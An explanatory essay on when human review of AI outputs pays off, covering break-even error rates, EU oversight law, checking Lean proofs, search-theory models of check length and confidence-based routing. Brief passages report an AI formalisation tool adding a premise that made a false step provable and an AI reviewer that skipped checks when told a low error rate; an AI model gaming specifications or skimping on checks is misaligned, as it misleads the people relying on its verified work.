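A success rate can also help when people refuse to put a price on an error, as Deming did for products that could injure or kill. A hospital may not want to value a missed diagnosis in staff time, but it can decide how many missed diagnoses it will tolerate.

Choosing a target error rate still implies a value for preventing an error. Suppose the refund office won't put a number on unfairness to customers, and instead decides to cut its error rate from 4% to 2%. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, it has to check 250 of the 300 weekly decisions. That takes 750 minutes and prevents six errors, so by choosing the target the office has accepted that preventing an error is worth at least 125 minutes of review.

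This implied price is useful even to someone who thinks the harm has no true price. If one department spends 125 minutes to prevent an unfair refusal and another won't spend ten, moving some review time to the second would prevent more unfair refusals. Arithmetic can't settle how to compare harms that differ in kind, such as a lost job and a leaked medical record.

### Reasons for review besides catching errors

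Some people hold that certain decisions, such as dismissing an employee or taking a child into care, need a person regardless of how the cost of checking compares with the cost of error. One reason is accountability, since somebody should have to answer for the decision. A court can suspend a lawyer who files invented cases but can't suspend a chatbot. Another reason is contestability, meaning that the person affected should be able to put their side to someone who can change the outcome. Others appeal to dignity, arguing that a decision this serious calls for another human being's attention, which a machine can't give even when its answer is right.

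None of these reasons depends on the error rate. If *B* is the value of having a person decide, measured in the same unit as the other costs, the condition for a worthwhile review becomes

*p* × *d* × *C* + *B* > *k*

and a large enough *B* justifies review even when the AI system is never wrong. People who think that no saving could justify leaving the decision to a machine would reject the formula and treat human review as a fixed requirement.

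The usual reply, that a nominal reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes provides none of this, seems right for contestability and dignity, which require someone to consider the case. It is only partly right for accountability. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The local counsel's involvement gave the court another person to hold responsible, but didn't stop the invented authorities from reaching the judge.

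*B* is therefore worth counting only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to decide differently, and all three add to *k*. (Even conscientious reviewers miss errors, but that affects *d*.) Providing human review only on request can reduce the cost. If one in twenty of the people affected asks for it, a reviewer can spend twenty times as long on each case as they could if they reviewed every case. This serves contestability well, but it misses people who don't know they can object or don't realise the decision was wrong.

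### What the law requires

European law already requires human involvement in some decisions, and the EU's AI Act will add further duties. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the law, like the break-even rule, requires more oversight where errors do more harm.

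Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are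 generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, questions whether Article 14 will do enough about over-reliance. It argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour.

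Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, which amounts to review on request.

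Adding a person at the end of the process doesn't always avoid the ban. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected to replacing a prohibition with something weaker. By March, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council agreed its position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance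 on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

Courts have been more direct about invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change in one southern US state's courts that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites Varun Magesh and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Even if current tools hallucinate a hundred times less often, the rate would still be several times the one in 2,200 at which a lookup pays for itself against a $55,000 penalty.

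## What a check costs and how long it should last

The cost of checking, *k*, depends on the kind of work and on how long the reviewer keeps looking. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, but deciding whether a contract protects the client takes much longer, and further reading never settles it completely.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, as the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished one in a minute or two. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, describes Wei's "verifier's law" as the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: it has an objective answer,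 a check takes seconds, a machine can check many answers at once, the result of a check closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

These conditions help in training an AI system, but an office reviewing one document also benefits from an objective answer and a quick check. If Wei is right, AI systems will tend to have their lowest error rates on work that is easy to check, leaving reviewers with work that is harder to check. Wei also notes that some work is harder to check than to produce. Verifying every fact in an article, for example, can take longer than writing it.

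In 2022 John Wentworth objected to the claim that verifying is generally easier than producing. People often take this idea from computer science, where problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to verify. But that is roughly how NP is defined, and for other problems verifying can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

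Critics replied that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth doubted that this would work against an adversary, who could look for a program that passes the test and also fools the customer.

The objection doesn't refute Wei, who claims only that some tasks are easier to verify. But it has a practical use, because whoever produces the work can often make it easier to check. For example, it is very hard to find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to give a product, but if the producer supplies them, anyone with a computer can multiply them and confirm the answer almost at once.

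Sudoku is easy to check because its rules cover every possible error. If each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, and the printed digits haven't changed, the solution is right.

A contract with a missing clause doesn't come with such a list. If a colleague says that nothing in it limits the client's liability, the reviewer can confirm this in a few minutes. Without that hint, the reviewer has to think of every clause that ought to be there. Wentworth's critics were right that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. A good precedent supplies the list, so checking the contract becomes more like checking a Sudoku.

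Some parts of a literature review take much longer to check than others. Suppose an AI system writes a review with 60 references. Confirming that the works exist might take a minute per reference, or one hour in total. Confirming that each work supports the sentence that cites it might take 15 minutes per reference, or 15 hours in total. To find out whether the review omits an important paper, the reviewer has to repeat much of the literature search. The office could shorten the 15 hours by asking the AI system to quote the supporting passage beside each reference, but this wouldn't reveal omissions.

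### Proofs that a machine can check

A machine-checked proof, like a Sudoku solution, is usually easier to check than to find. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a statement and its proof are both written as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step is valid. This lets people rely on proofs that are far too long for anyone to read.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and produced a billion lines of Rocq, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

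The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests cover only the inputs they try. For 239 of them, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash or memory error. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs assume a single-threaded program in a simplified model of Linux on one type of processor, and they don't rule out other bugs. For example, the proofs would still hold for an image library that turned every picture upside down.

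Bugs can also lie in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. But the article also reports a denial-of-service flaw, which the specification did not rule out, and a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

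### What still needs a reader

A valid proof is little use if it proves the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how much the code establishes about the others.

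Someone first has to read the formal statement and compare it with the theorem in the paper. Xena finds that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. According to Xena, there is no reason to think the other statements are wrong, but nobody has checked them all yet.

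A mistake in a formal statement can be very small. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false version, but a slip that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The tool added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of its formal statements past Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5%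 were faithful to the original mathematics.

The effort needed to read the statement varies enormously. Anyone who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the Fermat example in moments. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code, because Lean's standard library lacks some of the concepts. Even running the kernel can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

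Experts also get formal statements wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write code with proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark uses these specifications as the reference when it scores AI systems.

The kernel therefore catches nearly all invalid steps but never catches a wrong statement, so reviewers should spend their time on the statement. They may also want to understand the proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) complains that most of OpenAI's write-ups are "impenetrable". A mathematician who wanted to know why a theorem is true could reasonably count such a paper as an error, even if its proof were flawless.

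### When a person has to read the whole draft

Most office work has no formal statement for a machine to check, so a person has to read it. GDPval, a set of professional tasks OpenAI published in 2025 to test AI systems, came with an early estimate of how long this takes. Lijo (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Counting the Bandages*.

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing it took 109. GPT-5's draft was better than the expert's own work 39% of the time. GDPval's formula assumes that the expert rejects the other 61% and does those tasks from scratch. The average time with AI is then

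4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. If the expert instead asks for new drafts until one is good enough, they need about 2.6 drafts on average. That takes 291 minutes and makes them 1.39 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement had said that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that leaves out review.

GPT-5 is now an old model, and experts would presumably accept more drafts from a better one. By the same formula, they would be 2.1 times as fast if they accepted 80% of drafts. If they accepted every draft, they would be only 3.6 times as fast, because review would still take 109 minutes. Lijo gives 3.6 as the upper limit for GPT-5 too, since some rejected drafts might need only trivial fixes.

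Reviewing every draft for 109 minutes makes less sense as the drafts improve. Even if the review catches every error, at an error rate of 61% it saves time only if an uncaught error would waste more than about three hours. At an error rate of 5%, an uncaught error would have to waste more than 36 hours. For better drafts, a shorter review may be better than either a full review or none.

### How long to look

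To choose the length of a check, we need to know how the catch rate grows with time. Lijo takes the answer from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If a searcher looks steadily and never gets a better idea of where the target is, the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same throughout the search. The chance that the searcher still hasn't found it therefore falls exponentially.

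Let *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) be the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. It measures how hard errors are to find, not how long the reviewer looks. If the reviewer looks for *t* minutes, the catch rate is

*d* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*κ*)

With *κ* at 5 minutes, the reviewer catches 18% of errors in the first minute, 63% within five minutes and 95% within fifteen.

The check costs *t* minutes, so *k* = *t*. The average gain from checking, *p* × *d* × *C* − *k*, becomes

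*p* × *C* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*κ*)) − *t*

After *t* minutes, looking for a little longer prevents harm at a rate of *p* × (*C*/*κ*) × *e*^(−*t*/*κ*) minutes for each minute spent. At the start, when *t* is zero, this is *p* × *C*/*κ*. If that is less than one, the reviewer shouldn't begin. The threshold error rate is therefore

*p*† = *κ*/*C*

Above this threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking prevents exactly one minute of harm. Setting the rate equal to one and solving for *t* gives the best length:

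*t* = *κ* × ln(*p*/*p*†)

In Lijo's example, an error takes up 600 minutes if it escapes and 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it, so *C* is 590 minutes. With *κ* at 5 minutes, *p*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows the formulas' results for five error rates. Its last column gives escaped errors as a share of all outputs.

| Error rate (*p*) | Best length of check | Catch rate (*d*) | Escaped errors |
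|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | no check | 0% | 0.5% |

A long check can take more time than it saves, even when a shorter one would save time overall. At an error rate of 2%, a fifteen-minute check produces an average net loss of almost 4 minutes per output, while a four-minute check produces a net gain of 2.5 minutes.

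The same method shows whether the imaginary office's checks are the right length, assuming each catches 60% of errors. For refund decisions, which take three minutes to check, *κ* is about 3.3 minutes and the best length is 2.9 minutes, so the current length is almost exactly right. For contract clauses, which take 30 minutes to check, *κ* is about 33 minutes and the best length is 43 minutes. A 43-minute check would catch 73% of errors and raise the weekly gain from 70 hours to about 75, but it would take reviewers another 21 hours a week.

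Meeting summaries should still go unchecked, because their error rate of 5% is below their *p*† of 22%. The exception is summaries of meetings with bad sound, because 30% of those summaries contain errors. A four-minute check of them takes more time than it saves at this catch rate. A skim of about a minute and a half does save time, though only 15 minutes a week for the office.

### Why a better AI system may not reduce escaped errors

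In the table, the share of escaped errors is the same at an error rate of 1% as at 30%. The reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute of checking, and that point depends only on *κ* and *C*. The reviewer reaches it sooner with a better AI system. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves *κ* × ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes per output, as long as the rate stays above *p*†. Fewer errors escape only when the error rate falls below *p*†, where the reviewer doesn't check.

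Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If *κ* fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of escaped errors would halve, to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best check would shorten from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, but at 1% it would lengthen from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because each minute of checking would catch more errors.

Lijo presents this as a formal version of Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's 2024 argument that AI assistance is useful mainly because people can verify it, and less because it is accurate. Their paper argues that when an AI system advises a decision-maker, explanations of the advice rarely help the two do better together than either would alone. Under the search model, one possible reason is that a fluent explanation leaves *κ* unchanged if the reader can't test it. A link to the right page of a source lowers *κ*, and an AI tool that points out suspicious passages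 might too.

### The cost of too much trust

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careless analyst spends 28 fewer minutes on the brief, but someone will later have to deal with the two wrong figures.

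The search model gives the average cost of this mistake. Suppose the reviewer believes that the error rate is *p*/*m*, when it is really *p*. The check is then too short by *κ* × ln *m* minutes, and *m* times as many errors escape. Under the best policy, escaped errors cost *p*† × *C* = *κ* minutes per output, so the extra ones cost *κ* × (*m* − 1). Subtracting the time saved gives a net loss of

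*κ* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

If *κ* is 5 minutes, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves 11.5 minutes of checking per output but loses 45 more minutes to missed errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. These figures hold when the true error rate is above 8.5%. Below that, the reviewer doesn't check at all, and the net loss is smaller.

Overestimating the error rate does less damage than underestimating it. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking but prevents errors worth 4.5 minutes, for a net loss of 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards a longer check, especially since showing that the rate is below 0.85% would take hundreds of careful audits.

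In an experiment with management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may also have had little at stake and sensibly kept their checks short. The published data can't separate these explanations.

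### Where the search model breaks down

The formulas assume that each output has at most one error that matters and that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve. They also assume that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look, raises no false alarms, and properly repairs any error they find.

If the reviewer instead stops as soon as they find an error, Lijo calculates that 0.60% of outputs contain an escaped error when the error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%. Slightly more errors would therefore escape with a better AI system. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic formula no longer held and the share of escaped errors varied with the error rate, but over-trust still never improved the quality of the work.

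Preparation time makes a larger difference. If the reviewer had to read background documents for five minutes before they could spot any errors, a check in the example would be worth starting only at error rates above about 2.7%, instead of 0.85%. If the AI system's error rate then fell from 3% to 2.5%, the reviewer would be right to stop checking, and the share of outputs with uncaught errors would rise from 0.85% to 2.5%. The office would still be better off, because the time saved would be worth more than the extra errors cost.

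*κ* may rise as AI systems improve, if Furze is right that their errors become harder to catch. If *κ* doubled to 10 minutes while the error rate fell from 30% to 3%, the best length for a check would fall from 18 minutes to 6, but twice as many errors would go undetected.

### A small test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the search model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked short financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and a missed error counts as 600, so checking everything saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

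The catch rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as the exponential curve predicts. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them. But in 96% of the reviews where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine. When the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or more, it always checked every line.

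The reviewer behaved as if it were following Deming's all-or-none rule, although partial checks would have been slightly better. At an error rate of 5%, the average loss, including the harm from escaped errors, would have been about 23 minutes with one lookup, compared with 27 for nine and 30 for none.

No errors escaped when the reviewer checked every line, because nine lookups always found the error. The search model, by contrast, assumes that a search is never complete, so the experiment couldn't show whether a better AI system leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged. According to Lijo, the prediction that making work easier to verify reduces escaped errors is also untested.

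The evidence on over-trust is clearer. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. With the true rate, it always checked and missed no errors. Based on the stated times for checks and missed errors, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

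The experiment tested a single AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had planned to test the reviewer on natural errors too, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. For 20 of these briefs, the reviewer had no information about the drafter's error rate. It checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

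## Predicting which outputs are wrong

With a perfect reviewer, the office saves time by checking only the summaries of meetings with bad sound, though it would lose time by checking every summary. Bad sound is a crude warning, since 70% of the summaries it flags are right. The office could save more time if every summary came with a score for how likely it is to be right. It would then release the summaries that score above a threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. Researchers call this selective prediction, and Chow's rule is an early version of it.

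The simplest way to get the score is to ask the AI system for its confidence as a percentage. Developers with access to a model's internals can use the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, which takes more computing time. Developers can also train a second model on past outputs to predict which new ones will be wrong.

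### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of outputs that the office releases without review. Selective risk is the share of those released outputs that are wrong. Both depend on the threshold.

Suppose the office has ten summaries of meetings with bad sound, and three contain errors. The table lists all ten from highest to lowest stated confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the office releases that summary and all those above it.

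| Stated confidence | Summary | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 93% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 86% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 82% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 70% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 50% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Here it stays at zero for the first three summaries, jumps to 25%, falls to 14% and ends at 30%, the error rate of the whole batch. A perfect score would rank the three errors last, keeping the curve at zero until coverage passed 70%. A useless score would keep the curve near 30% throughout. The curve's average height, a one-number summary, is about 15% here, compared with 6% for a perfect score and 30% for a useless one.

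### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks outputs well if the wrong ones tend to get lower scores than the right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The ten summaries form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right one scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

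Confidence scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The ten scores average 82%, but only 70% of the summaries are right, so the AI system is overconfident on this batch.

A threshold based on costs needs both properties. Checking a summary takes 4 minutes and an error loses the office 20, so the break-even error rate with a perfect reviewer is 20%. The office should therefore release any summary with at least an 80% chance of being right. If it treats the scores as accurate probabilities, it checks only the last three summaries. This takes 12 minutes and prevents two errors, a net saving of 28 minutes, compared with 20 for checking all ten. But one of the four summaries with scores from 82% to 93% is also wrong. Their error rate is 25%, which is above the break-even rate, and checking them too would have raised the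 net saving to 32 minutes.

Worse calibration can make the same ranking useless. If the system gave the ten summaries scores between 90% and 99%, in the same order as before, the office would check none of them. If it gave every summary 70%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish one summary from another, so the office would check all ten, as Deming's all-or-none rule recommends.

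Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. After checking enough past outputs, an office can replace each confidence score with the accuracy it observed for scores in that range, such as 75% for scores between 82% and 93%. This generally keeps the outputs in the same order, so it doesn't help when the scores rank them badly.

A score can also be right on average but badly wrong for the cases that matter most. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) studied a technique that gives a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. When one kind of case is rare, such as fraud or machine failure, the technique can meet the chosen rate overall while including the right answer for 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of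 case raised the rate for rare cases by 62 percentage points on average across 15 datasets. Likewise, the office should check the calibration of refund refusals separately from that of approvals, because a wrong refusal costs seven times as much as a wrong approval.

### Allowing for the reviewer's accuracy

Routing by confidence depends only on how likely the AI system is to be wrong. Another method, learning to defer, trains a rule to decide whether the model or a particular person should handle a case, using records of how well each has done on similar cases.

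Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for passing cases from one decider to another. The second decider in their paper is a more expensive model, but the same mathematics applies to a person. Let *q* be the probability that the AI system is right about a case, *a* the probability that the reviewer is right, and *c* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The case should go to the reviewer when

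*a* − *q* > *c*

Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error. For a garbled recording, the AI system has a 60% chance of getting a disputed point right, and a reviewer who missed the meeting has a 65% chance. For a technical discussion, the system has an 80% chance and the reviewer, an engineer, has a 99% chance. Reviewing the least confident outputs first would put the garbled recording ahead of the technical discussion. A rule that compares the benefit of review with its cost would select only the technical discussion, because review must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points to be worth its cost, and it adds 19 points for the discussion but 5 for the recording.

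If the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, ranking cases by the model's confidence alone puts them in the best order for review. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this ranking can do badly when the reviewer is a specialist who is good at only some cases, or when the right answers are so noisy that neither the model nor the reviewer can do better than guessing.

With several reviewers, the rule sends each case to the person whose fee plus expected cost of errors is lowest, as Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. The paper extends the rule to decide what information that person should get. Extra information is worth buying if it reduces the expected cost of the person's errors by more than its price, and it may help one person much more than another. Under this rule, the office might send a clause to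 a junior employee with the firm's precedent attached, instead of to a solicitor who charges more.

The data are hard to get because somebody has to record reviewers' decisions and find out how often they were right, on enough cases to show which kinds they judge well. In the river study, Yu and colleagues tried two versions of learning to defer, trained on 707 days of simulated expert decisions. These cost 1.05 and 1.31 units a day, at least two and a half times as much as routing by plain confidence. However, both versions were adapted for an existing model, while the full methods train the model and the routing rule together.

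### Sixteen AI systems on clinical audits

How much review a system needs depends heavily on its confidence score. Chatrath and colleagues showed this when they applied READY, their method for choosing an oversight policy, to audits of hospital records. In each audit, an AI agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and give a verdict of yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous, along with its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen agent systems each carried out 750 audits.

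The researchers used half the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The target was for 76% of final verdicts to be right, counting both those released directly and those sent to a person. For each system, they chose the threshold that required the least review while beating the target by five percentage points on the first half. The system qualified if the results on the second half gave 95% confidence that it met the target.

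The table compares two systems with almost the same accuracy. The first two rows come from the first half of the audits, and the other rows come from the second half. The fourth row follows from the study's figures for review and overall accuracy.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Audits sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
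| Accuracy of audits released without review | 78% | 84% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, 66.4%, but the highest AUROC, 0.711. A buyer who compares only benchmark accuracy therefore can't tell how much review each system will require.

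The amount of review also depends on how finely a system states its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and its only policy that met the target was to review every audit. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 62% review, while MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate and worse at ranking, needed only 34%. Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points, so some of the review raised accuracy beyond the target. Overshooting doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 overshot by more and still needed less review. The size of that advantage could differ at another target.

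A threshold chosen to suit the data can also look better than it is. GLM-5.2 needed only 10.9% review and reached 76.2% on the second half, but it didn't qualify because its true rate could easily have been below 76%. Over a range of targets, 95% of thresholds qualified when the researchers included the five-point margin, but only 46% did when they left it out.

No person reviewed these audits. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, regardless of which ones they received. But reviewers would receive the audits on which the AI system was least confident, and clinicians may find those difficult too. The assumption also means that review can't raise overall accuracy above 90%. To reach 85% accuracy, every system would have needed a person to review more than 90% of the audits.

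The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation and data-labelling services to companies that build or use AI. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary benchmarks aren't enough to decide whether an AI system is ready for use.

### A better ranking that cost more

An office could train a separate score to try to improve on a model's stated confidence. Yu and colleagues built one, called EcoTrust, for the model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. EcoTrust combines the model's confidence with other signals, including how much its component models disagree and how far the day's measurements are from the training data. The costs were again 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

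EcoTrust ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869), but it cost more (0.567 units a day versus 0.416). Extra review accounts for 0.13 of the 0.151-unit difference, because EcoTrust sent 44% of days to the reviewer, compared with 31% for plain confidence. The rest came from errors on days that nobody reviewed.

The likely cause is poor calibration at very low risks. The break-even error rate for a prediction of safe water is only 1%, so the score has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. EcoTrust learned from 1,195 days, and the predictor was wrong on only about 98 of them, which is too few to estimate such small probabilities well. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

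The results differed for other predictors. When the researchers made one deliberately overconfident, EcoTrust cut its daily cost from 1.478 units to 0.566. EcoTrust was cheaper than plain confidence for six of the twelve standard predictors. A simpler method that only recalibrated the confidence for each type of answer was also cheaper for six, and the two methods had almost the same average cost. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from recalibration, which an office could try before paying for a more elaborate score.

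The river is a fairly easy test, since a rule that uses only the month is right on 94.1% of days, more than the predictor's 92.7%. The study used illustrative costs and simulated reviewers, so its figures show how ranking and cost can diverge but are of little use for estimating what an office would save.

### How well calibrated are language models?

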